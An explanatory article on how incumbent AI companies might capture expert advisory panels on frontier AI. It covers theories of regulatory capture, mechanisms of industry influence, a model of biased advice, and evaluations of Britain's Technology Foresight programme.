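# Capture of expert advisory panels on frontier AI by incumbent companies

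## What is an advisory panel on frontier AI, and what would it mean for companies to capture one?

An advisory panel is a group of people from outside the civil service whom a government or an international body appoints to advise it. The panel cannot make rules. Governments have long appointed such panels on technical subjects such as medicines and energy, and they now appoint them on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code and generating images.

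A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these systems. They have a large stake in what the panels recommend, and they employ or fund many of the people who know the technology best. This raises the worry of regulatory capture, in which industry influence leads to policy that harms the public interest.

### Why governments need panels, and why the expertise sits in companies

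Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. For several of the largest systems, developers no longer disclose the training code, dataset size, training duration or number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades developers out of 100 on how much they reveal, and the average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. The index's compilers suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

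More publication would close only part of the gap between developers and outsiders. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of developers' advantage over outsiders in lawsuits about AI. Access to the model and its data gets most of the attention. The others include records of design decisions, logs of use after release, and the computing power and software tools needed for testing. Expertise is another, since a party needs it even to ask for the right documents or rebut a technical claim. A panel of outsiders faces much the same disadvantages as a litigant.

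The gap is widest for systems that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. A regulator also needs facts such as a system's training compute and capabilities to establish that it has jurisdiction, but it cannot demand those facts until it has jurisdiction. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers write these summaries themselves.

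Officials have to make decisions about frontier AI before the evidence is conclusive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Appointing a panel is a fairly cheap way to get expert judgement on such decisions, but much of the available expertise comes from industry. Of the 102 witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI in 2025, 37% came from industry and 15% from academia, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). Hearings differ from panels, but both draw on much the same pool of people. A government that appointed only people with no company ties would exclude most of those with inside knowledge of the systems.

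### Four kinds of panel

The proper role of industry on an advisory panel depends on the panel's job. Independent members serve for their personal expertise and should not speak for any organisation, while representative members serve to speak for a company, a sector or some other interest.

| Kind of panel | Its job | Typical members | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific assessment panel | Establish what the evidence shows | Researchers, as independent members | A review of the evidence, often without policy recommendations |
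| Stakeholder forum | Bring out what the affected groups want and would accept | Representative members from companies, unions and civil society | A record of positions, sometimes a compromise |
| Foresight or strategy panel | Look years or decades ahead and set priorities | A mix of executives and researchers | Scenarios, a roadmap, or a list of research and investment priorities |
| Standing committee | Advise a minister or regulator on decisions as they come up | Mostly independent members, on fixed terms | Recommendations on particular decisions |

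The *International AI Safety Report* comes from a process of the first kind. Its writing team has full discretion over the text. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comment on a draft, as do reviewers from companies and civil society, and the writers adopt comments where they think it appropriate. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so a company that wanted to slant it would have to change the report's account of the evidence, which other researchers can check.

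A foresight panel is harder to check because nobody has data on the future, so it's difficult to tell a slanted list of priorities from an honest guess that happens to suit the people making it. In a stakeholder forum, a company's representative is supposed to argue for the company. Problems arise if the organisers invite five companies and one union, or if a minister later treats the resulting compromise as neutral expert opinion. A standing committee is closest to actual decisions, so influence over it is probably worth the most. Real panels often combine these jobs, so a person whom the government appointed to speak for a company may end up voting on what the science shows.

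### The two parts of capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. By this definition, a bad AI law that a government wrote through its own haste is not capture, and neither is a good law that a company persuaded a ministry to adopt. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, since it gives regulators technical knowledge and insight into the industry that they would otherwise lack.

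Because a panel makes no rules, companies can capture policy through it only if they bias its advice and that advice then influences policy. Wei and colleagues describe a similar chain in which companies can influence academics, think tanks and the media, who in turn influence policymakers. If a minister shelves a biased report and does something else, the companies have only attempted capture.

Capture can lead to rules that are too weak or to rules that shut out rivals. The theory was originally concerned with rules that shut out rivals. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He argued that a powerful industry would seek rules from the state rather than money because a subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, whereas a limit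 on entry keeps the gains with existing firms. Quotas on oil imports, for instance, cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. A cash payment of half that might have been worth as much to the refiners if they had not had to share it with every new refiner.

Stigler also proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Rules could also hold back a competing industry. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler found that states set looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat to the railways.

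The equivalent for frontier AI would be a licence that only the largest developers could afford to obtain. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI who speak of regulatory capture have this model in mind, but the experts they interviewed worried more about rules that are too weak. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and David Moss of Harvard Business School use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where companies weaken the rules, or their enforcement, below what the public interest requires. A company could pursue both kinds of capture at once, for example by backing licences for newcomers while fighting liability for its own products.

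### What it takes to prove it

Carpenter and Moss reject Stigler's view that one can infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. Nearly every rule moves money from some people to others, so nearly every rule has winners, and companies can gain by accident or because the rule is good for everybody. A company's motive to capture a regulator doesn't prove capture either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of early capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only that one interested person predicted capture.

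They ask for three things instead:

1. **A defeasible account of the public interest.** "Defeasible" means that others could show it to be wrong. For an AI panel, the person alleging capture has to say what good policy would have been, and why, in terms definite enough to argue with.
2. **A shift of policy away from that account and towards what the industry wants.** This requires some point of comparison, such as an earlier draft of the rule.
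3. **Action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.** There are two demands here. Companies must have deliberately pushed for the change, and there must be reason to think that the push worked. An email in which a company asks a panel to delete a recommendation would go towards the first. It would do little for the second if the panel had already decided to delete it.

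This standard is very hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest of any American case, and they find proof elusive even there. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book in The New Rambler, judges the definition exceptionally demanding, chiefly because the public interest is so hard to identify. Causation is also hard to prove. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, explains in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that even when lobbying is visible, nobody can observe its influence, which is the difference between what a regulator did and what it would have done without the lobbying. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are currently the more common error.

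Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test of intent than Wei and colleagues do. The difference matters for panels because experts who trained and worked in an industry may sincerely share the views common there, and may give harmful advice without any company having planned it. Carpenter and Moss would call that capture only if companies had set out to shape the climate of opinion for their own benefit. Wei and colleagues also count cases in which companies merely take advantage of existing social ties and shared assumptions.

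Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off scrapping the policy or replacing it entirely. By the same reasoning, evidence that companies have had some undue influence on a panel is a reason to repair the panel, but usually not to abolish it.

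### Why counting company members is not enough

Take an invented case. A government appoints nine people to advise on whether AI developers should have to report serious safety incidents within three days. Six of the nine work for AI companies. They know how such incidents unfold, and they recommend mandatory reporting, on a form that a small firm can complete in an afternoon. The government adopts the proposal. Industry had a majority and plainly influenced the result, but the public has gained by it, so this isn't capture. (Had the six designed a form that only a large compliance department could fill in, the same majority might have produced a case of Stigler's kind.)

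Suppose instead that the six are university researchers with no ties to any company. The panel has no incident data, so its secretariat, the staff who prepare its papers, asks the largest developer for some. The developer wants to prevent the rule, so it hands over only the records of its mildest incidents. The researchers reason carefully from what they have and conclude that voluntary reporting is enough, and the government drops its plan. Although no company had a seat on the panel, this case meets all of Carpenter and Moss's conditions, provided that mandatory reporting would have served the public.

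### Safety and competitiveness are both public interests

Most real disputes are hard to settle because of that proviso. Competitiveness is the ability of a country's companies to gain or keep markets and technical leads against foreign rivals. It benefits the companies, but also their workers, the treasury and, some would add, national security. Protection from dangerous AI is a public interest too. Wei and colleagues asked experts which goals of AI regulation would serve the public, and between them the experts named 14 distinct goals, including both harm prevention and competitiveness.

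Suppose the panel in the invented case had seen all the data and still advised against mandatory reporting because it thought reporting would slow domestic developers while foreign ones raced ahead. Someone who puts safety first will suspect corrosive capture, while someone who fears losing the technical lead will think the panel weighed the costs properly. They could agree on every fact about who lobbied whom and still disagree about capture, because they have different views of the public interest. Coglianese describes the same split in American regulation generally, where the left sees capture in weak laws and lax enforcement and the right sees it in strict laws that burden small firms and new competitors. Coglianese adds that industry pressure may do no harm if it only offsets a regulator's tendency to impose costs far out of proportion to the benefits.

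People also apply the label in self-serving ways. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (Yackee, 2022) studied interest groups that had taken part in making 41 regulations and guidance documents at the US Food and Drug Administration. All the groups received the same definition of capture, but those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say it applied. An accusation of capture is therefore weak evidence on its own, whether it comes from a safety campaign or a start-up.

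In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes a legislature has passed as one possible measure of the public interest, then looking for places where industry has moved policy away from them. This suits an established regulator with a clear law to apply, but it helps less with frontier AI, where a panel may be advising on whether to have a law at all. The nearest substitute is the panel's mandate, which sets out in writing what it must advise on, for whom and by when. Critics can compare the advice with the mandate if it specifies how to weigh competitiveness against safety, but if it lists both goals without ranking them, they have no agreed baseline for measuring a shift.

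## By what mechanisms can companies steer a panel's advice?

A panel's mandate is a useful baseline only if companies did not help write it, and they may well have. Companies can also influence who joins the panel, what evidence its members read, how the discussion goes and what the report recommends. Wei and colleagues list 15 mechanisms by which companies influence AI policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with policy experts, mostly in the United States, and asked which of these mechanisms AI companies were using. Their list concerns lawmakers and officials, and much of the research behind it is about regulators of banks and pollution, so applying it to advisory panels requires some inference.

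### Writing the mandate

Agenda-setting is influence over which questions, risks, options and measures anyone considers at all. Experts raised it in 15 of the 17 interviews, more often than any other mechanism. In the invented example of the incident-reporting panel, a company could have suggested that the mandate be limited to how to make voluntary reporting work. If the ministry had agreed, even honest, independent and well-informed members might never have considered a mandatory rule, and the company would not have needed to influence anyone afterwards.

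The experts interviewed described several ways in which companies influence what policymakers focus on. Some companies hold workshops on which harms from AI matter most. An AI ethics researcher said that the heavy focus on generating text and images means that other uses, such as policing, surveillance and warfare, are ignored. Other experts said that companies' voluntary rules, such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, can become the starting point for regulation. A panel that starts from a company's policy will probably spend its time amending it.

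Companies can also steer the debate toward technical details. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over such details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more. A British policy expert said that focusing on technical details turns a political issue, in which many groups have a stake, into a technocratic one.

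Much of this is harmless or useful. Wei and colleagues note that self-regulation can often be beneficial. Companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its AI race with China, and they may be sincere, or even right. It becomes a problem when such a claim is written into the mandate as a premise, because the panel then has no occasion to examine it.

### Filling the independent seats

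Governments that want independent members usually look to universities, where companies fund many labs and academics who study large models often depend on companies for computing power. Experts discussed this "academic capture" in 10 interviews. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes scholars who draw a technology company's salary while publishing under a university's name, and companies that sponsor doctoral programmes and the main conferences on the harms of algorithms. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled asking a small group of strong critics of corporate influence at such a conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and finding that a large percentage had.

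Funding can bias a panel towards companies without changing anyone's mind. The former congressional staffer said that companies can support people whose sincere views already suit them. Suppose that a hundred professors hold a range of views on incident reporting, and companies fund the twenty who think it unnecessary. Those twenty can then hire more researchers, publish more and become better known. If an official appoints the most prominent people in the field, the panel will lean towards the companies, though its members can truthfully say that the funding didn't change their views. A declaration of interests would disclose the grants but not show who would have been prominent without them.

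The pool of candidates could become slanted in this way. The best evidence on the separate question of how much a financial tie changes a member's advice comes from panel votes in medicine.

### Supplying the evidence

A panel on frontier AI needs facts that only the developers hold. In nine interviews, experts said that companies exploit this, usually by withholding information. OpenAI, for example, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Companies also release information that helps them, such as selected examples of responsible use, which shape officials' idea of good practice. Each example may be true, so a panel that checks them one by one may not notice that the selection is one-sided.

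Much of the evidence also reaches policymakers through advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, hearings and social events), which came up in 13 interviews. Industry organisations hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. In Europe, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year were with industry. An expert at a technical research organisation thought the appearance of industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. Trade associations help create that appearance, and large companies may have more control over the associations' decisions than small ones do. If a panel hears from three large developers and two trade associations, all five may therefore present the same view.

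Too much information can do as much damage as too little. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens when US agencies write rules:

1. The law obliges an agency to consider every comment on a proposed rule, and sets no limit on the number or length of comments. (An American appeals court, by contrast, limits the pages of a brief.)
2. Companies with money and technical staff send in a great deal of detailed material, partly because each well-supported point could later serve in a lawsuit.
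3. The agency writes longer and more technical rules to protect itself from such lawsuits.
4. Groups with little money can no longer afford to read everything, and they also find it harder to explain to donors why the issue matters. They drop out.
5. The agency now faces a one-sided record and one likely litigant.

One Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule drew 481 commenters, and handling their comments took 1,600 hours of staff time in a single week. In a study of the agency's rules on hazardous air pollutants, industry sent over 76% of the comments and took part in every rulemaking. Public-interest representatives, including state and local regulators, took part in fewer than half of the rulemakings and sent about 5% of the comments. Between the proposed and final versions of a rule, the agency made, on average, more than ten changes that weakened it and two that strengthened it.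 Wagner presumes that the weakening changes answered industry's demands. That seems likely, though the results were preliminary. Some of those changes may also have fixed mistakes, since companies know most about what compliance involves.

Wagner's mechanism works even on officials who are determined to resist, and even when the companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. Without that intent, it wouldn't count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, but the public would be no better off than if the manipulation were deliberate.

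Advisory panels are better defended against information overload than agencies are. A panel can usually set page limits and ignore repetition, and it has less to fear from lawsuits because it makes no rules. Only one of the 17 interviews touched on information overload in AI policy, when an expert mentioned the many industry comments on a risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST. The greater danger for a panel is its secretariat. Part-time members may read only the summary, so whoever condenses several thousand pages into twenty decides what information reaches them.

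### Around the table

Panel members with good evidence still have to decide whom to believe. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American bank regulators so often took the banks' side before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Kwak's explanation is cultural capture, in which shared identity, status and social ties influence regulators without payment or pressure. People more readily adopt a view from someone in their own group, someone they look up to, or someone they know. Self-interest does not fully explain the regulators' behavior, because many may have believed that free financial markets served the public.

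Experiments and field studies provide some support for each of these mechanisms. Trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. In a bargaining game, players offered more money to people labelled "star", although the experimenters had in effect assigned the label by chance. Supermarket cashiers' productivity depended on the productivity of colleagues behind them who could watch them work, but only if their shifts overlapped a good deal.

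Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff of a new consumer protection agency to a large financial company. An executive mistook someone for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and named the bank regulator they worked for.

None of this proves that cultural capture changed a policy. Bargaining games and supermarket tills are very different from committee meetings, and Kwak accepts that in most cases it will be impossible to show that culture decided the outcome. Kwak (2016) repeats this concession in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, noting that regulators always have several reasons for a decision and that data on their social lives are scarce. Still, Kwak argues that rules against only bribery and similar conduct leave other kinds of influence unchecked, and that a government should at least make that choice deliberately.

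Cultural capture should matter most where an issue is complex and experts disagree, as with frontier AI, because people then rely on cues about whom to trust. Experts mentioned status in seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews. One said executives who oppose regulation disparage outside experts as outdated and praise "the builders", who supposedly don't fear AI because they understand it. Another said politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". But no interviewee thought officials had come to identify with the AI industry as bank regulators had with the banks.

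Panel members can also be swayed by groups other than industry. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the EPA, who tend to see themselves as protecting the environment from companies. A panel made up mostly of AI safety researchers might be too quick to believe other safety researchers and the figures they admire.

### Careers and the final draft

Panel members also have to think about their next job, grant or allocation of computing power. A member who might want to work at a company in five years has a reason not to annoy it, even if the company offers nothing. Such moves are common in finance, where 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. Kwak adds that these moves affect even people who would never take such a job, because their former colleagues and friends have taken one.

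The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues disagreed about how much this "revolving door" mattered in AI. Some thought it was a minor issue in early 2024, while others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret. An executive at an advocacy group compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s because both had few credible experts who were outside the industry and would stay there.

Companies probably exert most of their influence before members draft the report, but a company's representative can still obstruct the drafting. On a panel that works by consensus and has a deadline, someone who keeps reopening a paragraph may get it softened or dropped. The evidence for this in AI is thin, though one expert suggested that companies might be deliberately slowing down bodies that set AI standards. Campaign donations, which four experts considered important, have little effect on panel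 members, who don't stand for election, but may have more effect on the politicians who receive the report.

### What a government can learn from a biased adviser

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a government can only partly correct for an adviser's bias, even when it knows about the bias.

In a simple version of their model, the safeguard that the facts call for is a number s between 0 (no safeguard) and 1 (the strictest possible), with all values equally likely. Only the adviser knows s. The government wants to set the safeguard at s, while the adviser wants it lower by a fixed amount b, at s − b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the safeguard and the level it wants. The government knows b but can't check what the adviser says.

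Exact advice is impossible here. Suppose b is 0.2 and s is 0.7. If the government believed whatever figure it heard, the adviser would say 0.5. The government would foresee this and add 0.2 to every figure, so the adviser would subtract 0.4, and so on without end. The adviser can still give honest advice if it is vague. Suppose the adviser says just "low" or "high", depending on whether s is below or above 0.9. On hearing "low", the government knows that s lies between 0 and 0.9 and picks the middle, 0.45. On hearing "high", it picks 0.95. If s is exactly 0.9, the adviser wants 0.7, which is 0.25 away from both, and so doesn't care which word to use. For any lower s the adviser prefers the result of saying "low", and for any higher s the result of saying "high", so the adviser has no reason to lie.

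A dividing line at 0.5 would fail. The government would respond to "low" with 0.25 and to "high" with 0.75. An adviser who saw that s was 0.6 would want 0.4, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so the adviser would say "low" even though s was "high".

The government can tell apart at most N messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is less than 1 and b is the adviser's bias. When b is 0.05, the expression equals 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the limit is three. When b is 0.2, it equals 0.8 for two messages and 2.4 for three, so the limit is two. When b is 0.3, it equals 1.2 even for two messages, so the adviser can convey nothing.

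| Bias b | Messages | What each message tells the government about s | Safeguard it then sets | Cut in average squared error, compared with no advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53; 0.53 to 0.87; 0.87 to 1 | 0.27; 0.70; 0.93 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.9; 0.9 to 1 | 0.45; 0.95 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | none |

With a bias of 0.2, the adviser would give reassurance in nine cases out of ten, so reassurance is weak evidence and a warning is strong evidence. A government could reasonably treat a developer's warning to a panel about its own systems as strong evidence too, unless the developer would also gain from strict rules that shut out rivals.

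In this model, the government's safeguards average 0.5 in all three cases, just as they would if it knew s, but they are less precise. A government that didn't know about the bias would take the adviser at their word and set nearly every safeguard 0.2 too low. Its average squared error would still be smaller than the suspicious government's, because advice that is wrong by a steady 0.2 contains more information than one vague word. This supports listening to people with a moderate bias, though less strongly if weak safeguards do more harm than strict ones.

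*A Model of Expertise* (Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, 2001) considers two biased experts who advise a decision maker, here the government. Both know the relevant facts, and the second speaks after hearing the first. If both want weaker safeguards, the government does no better than if it consulted only the less biased one. If one wants weaker safeguards and the other wants stricter ones, consulting both helps, because each has a reason to contradict the other's exaggerations. A single round doesn't reveal everything the experts know, but a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can. This suggests that adding a second developer to an AI panel does little to help the government decide how strict a safeguard should be, whereas adding a committed critic of the industry helps even if the critic also exaggerates.

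In the model, the critic knows as much as the company, but critics of frontier AI companies rarely do. A critic who can't see a company's incident records can't identify false claims about them. Adding opposing members to a panel therefore does much less good if only one side has the data.

The model also omits verifiable evidence. If developers could prove their incident figures, a panel could treat silence as a bad sign. The developer with the best record would publish, then the second best would publish to avoid looking like the worst, and so on. This wouldn't work if the panel couldn't tell whether a developer had the figures.

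This account also leaves out reputation. A company that expects to advise many panels risks its reputation if it misleads one, but only if the facts come out while people still remember the advice. Concern for reputation can also distort advice in the opposite direction, if an honest company scientist overstates a danger to avoid looking like a lobbyist.

Cultural capture fits Crawford and Sobel's model worst. In the model, the adviser knows the truth and shades it, and the government knows the size of the adviser's bias. An adviser who has absorbed an industry's outlook believes the advice and doesn't know it is biased, so the adviser can't declare the bias on a form and the government doesn't know to correct for it.

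### Two studies of AI policy

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues also warn against concluding that companies had captured it.

Wei and colleagues counted how many experts considered each mechanism important, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The interviewer showed people a table of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The sample wasn't random. It consisted of one current and one former congressional staffer, five interviews with academics and researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers contacted nobody who was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI, so the people accused of influence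 had no chance to give their account. Advisory councils appear only in a footnote, where one European researcher suggests that too many industry members could enable capture.

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in companies they regulate), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection compiled by experts and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage between October 2023 and March 2025, around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters.

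Such a high rate is weak evidence of how common capture is, because news outlets report conflict and scandal, and the experts had chosen their articles for dealing with capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how common it is. The two sets of articles also differed greatly. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door in 24% against 5%. The categories were hard to apply, too. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which does not show that another team would arrive at the same list.

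The list is also broad. It includes "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", which a company can do without changing any policy, so an instance falls far short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture. Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments they saw as justifying capture. The most common, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Competitiveness came up in 12 articles, and in eight of those a government also repeated the industry's framing. Readers can seldom tell from a news report whether the government weighed the competitiveness argument or simply accepted it.

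## What do evaluations of national foresight programmes show about industry's influence on priorities?

Evaluators of a finished panel can read its papers and question its members, so they should know more about industry's influence than outsiders do. Foresight panels are an obvious case to examine because many governments have used them since the 1990s to decide which technologies deserve public research money, and business people have usually had seats. Britain started early and has run its programme in three different ways, which allows some comparison.

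### The first British panels

The programme grew out of a 1993 white paper, in which the government said public spending on science should create wealth and improve the quality of life. An advisory council had drawn up an earlier plan in 1986, but it was not carried out after a recommendation to leave foresight to industry. Industry then failed to take it up, according to Rader (2003), in *2nd United Kingdom Foresight Cycle 1999*.

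In 1994 the Office of Science and Technology appointed 15 panels, each for a sector such as chemicals, energy or financial services. They had to look 10 to 20 years ahead, work out which research would matter most, and advise on how public money could support science that creates national wealth. Research directors of major companies typically chaired the panels. According to *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), a review by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, the panels made over 360 recommendations. A steering group under the government's chief scientific adviser then picked 27 priority themes that cut across the sectors.

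The programme was designed to give industry influence, and one of its official aims was to bring companies and universities closer together. Proof that the panels listened to companies would therefore show only that the programme worked as intended. Capture would require a list of priorities that served certain companies at the expense of the country's wealth or quality of life.

The division into 15 sectors also affected what the panels could recommend. *Technology Foresight* (1995), an assessment by the council of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, called the division arbitrary and criticised the lack of public debate about it. Subjects that spanned two panels got too little attention. The environment at first shared a panel with agriculture and natural resources, and became more prominent only in a later reorganisation.

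### How the panels found members and evidence

The organisers looked for members by co-nomination, a method described in *The use of co-nomination to identify expert participants for Technology Foresight* (Nedeva, Georghiou and colleagues, 1996). An organiser asks a first group of experts who else knows the subject, then asks everyone they name the same question, and so on. People whom several others have named become candidates. *Mapping research fields using co-nomination* (Karaulova, Nedeva and Thomas), which uses the method to map a field of physics, describes it as based on reputation.

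Co-nomination favours well-connected people, and their advantage can be out of proportion to their number of contacts. Suppose an engineer at a large company sits on several trade committees and knows 40 of the people questioned, while an equally good engineer at a small firm knows four. Each acquaintance independently has a one-in-ten chance of naming the engineer they know. If it takes two nominations to become a candidate, the first engineer has a 92% chance and the second a 5% chance, so ten times as many contacts give nearly 18 times the chance of becoming a candidate.

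But this bias favours people with connections, and a professor who goes to every conference gains from it as much as a research director. How far it helped industry in 1994 depends largely on whom the organisers asked first. Having officials pick names from their own contacts would probably have been worse. The Royal Society praised the procedure for its openness and said it had no reason to think the panels' membership was unbalanced.

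Each panel also had to run a Delphi survey, a questionnaire sent out in at least two rounds so that people can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. One question concerned the prospect of computers reading continuous handwriting with over 99% accuracy. Havas and Weber (2017) explain in *The role of foresight in shaping the next production revolution* that the method is meant to let people learn from each other without undue influence from those who talk loudest or have the most prestige. The survey could have been a check on the cultural capture that Kwak describes.

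The panels made little use of the survey results. Many people found the survey cumbersome, and the Royal Society called it "largely worthless". The panels thought better of their workshops around the country, but without the survey they relied more heavily on their own members' judgement.

Those members also had less than 12 months from appointment to final report, and the senior people among them could not attend consistently. The Royal Society observed that the timetable and a shortage of secretarial support pushed panels to draw conclusions before fully analysing their data. Such conditions probably help anyone who arrives with a finished paper, which a large company can produce more easily than a small one.

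### Evidence of bias in the lists

The Royal Society made the most direct accusation. It wrote that nobody should try to align a panel's findings with the interests of one organisation, and that it had "sufficient anecdotal evidence" that this rule had not always been followed. It gave companies, government departments and political parties as examples of such organisations, but didn't say which had broken the rule, on which panel, or whether they had succeeded. The Society also had an interest in the matter, because it speaks for scientists, and much of its paper defends broad funding of basic research against applying the programme's priorities too strictly.

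POST reported a milder admission from panel members, who recognised that the priorities came from a somewhat subjective process and were influenced by the panel's membership. This falls well short of capture, but it does mean that, in the members' own view, the list would have changed if other people had sat on the panel.

The individual panels' reports don't look much like a list of favours to industry. The chemicals panel thought the biggest barrier to innovation was often "within companies themselves". The materials panel wanted the government to change attitudes in company boardrooms towards research. The panels on chemicals, communications, health and manufacturing all asked for broad public support for basic science.

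Companies benefit from publicly funded research, and the manufacturing panel wanted the science base to help industry buy in technology more intelligently, but Carpenter and Moss point out that a benefit to industry isn't proof of capture. No panel ranked its final priorities, so companies couldn't compete for the top place on a panel's list. The steering group ranked the priorities afterwards, which annoyed the Royal Society.

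### From a list of priorities to a research budget

The lists affected public money by three main routes, and POST looked at each of them in 1997.

1. **A new fund.** The Foresight Challenge offered £40 million over three years for joint research by universities and industry on the listed priorities. It drew over 500 applications in its first round and could pay for 24.
2. **An old scheme with a new purpose.** The government restricted LINK, which supported joint research by companies and universities, to foresight priorities. It had started 15 new projects since 1995, with £67.5 million of public money over their lifetime.
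3. **The research councils.** These bodies fund most academic research grants. The Office of Science and Technology claimed to have influenced them greatly, since a large share of their budgets went to subjects related to the priorities. POST concluded that this would probably have happened anyway, and that the programme had made a difference only at the margins.

The steering group's 27 themes had even less effect. Keenan (2003), in *Identifying emerging generic technologies at the national level*, found that people had mostly ignored them. A company that got its favourite technology into the themes would therefore often have gained nothing.

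Leaving a technology off the list seems to have had more effect than including it. The list had over 360 recommendations, so a place on it gave a subject little advantage over the others. But POST found that absence from the list appeared to be a "fatal handicap" for subjects such as nanotechnology when they competed for support. It warned that a fund restricted to the original priorities would freeze the agenda as people had seen it in 1994 or earlier.

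Omissions of this sort should worry anyone who appoints incumbents to a foresight panel. Executives know their present markets best, so they may overlook a technology that nobody in the industry sells yet, even if no one lobbies against it. Deliberate agenda-setting would leave the same gap in the list, but POST did not suggest that anyone had kept nanotechnology out on purpose.

POST also reported a widespread impression that the programme's message was not reaching the boardrooms of large companies. If those companies had been running the programme for their own benefit, their boards would probably have known about it.

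### The second cycle and its early end

The government relaunched the programme in 1999 with a more elaborate structure, and again in 2002 with a much simpler one.

| | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Started work | 1994 | 1999 | 2002 |
| Structure | 15 sector panels | 8 sector panels, 3 thematic panels, over 50 task forces | 3 or 4 projects at a time |
| Role of business | Research directors of major companies typically chaired panels | Organisers sought company chairmen and chief executives | Less prominent overall |
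| Committed client in government | The Office of Science and Technology, for the whole programme | Lacking for most of the work | A sponsoring minister for each project |

The second cycle gave organised interests more openings than the first had. Rader describes how the organisers tried to recruit more senior business people, and chose members more for breadth of view and drive than for expertise. Outside organisations ran another 30 or so "associate programmes" on topics that interested their own members. There was no Delphi survey. A panel that becomes the recognised voice of a sector is worth lobbying, and its members may start lobbying for the sector themselves. The cycle ended early, and Miles notes in *UK Foresight* that it had weaker links to innovation policy than the first.

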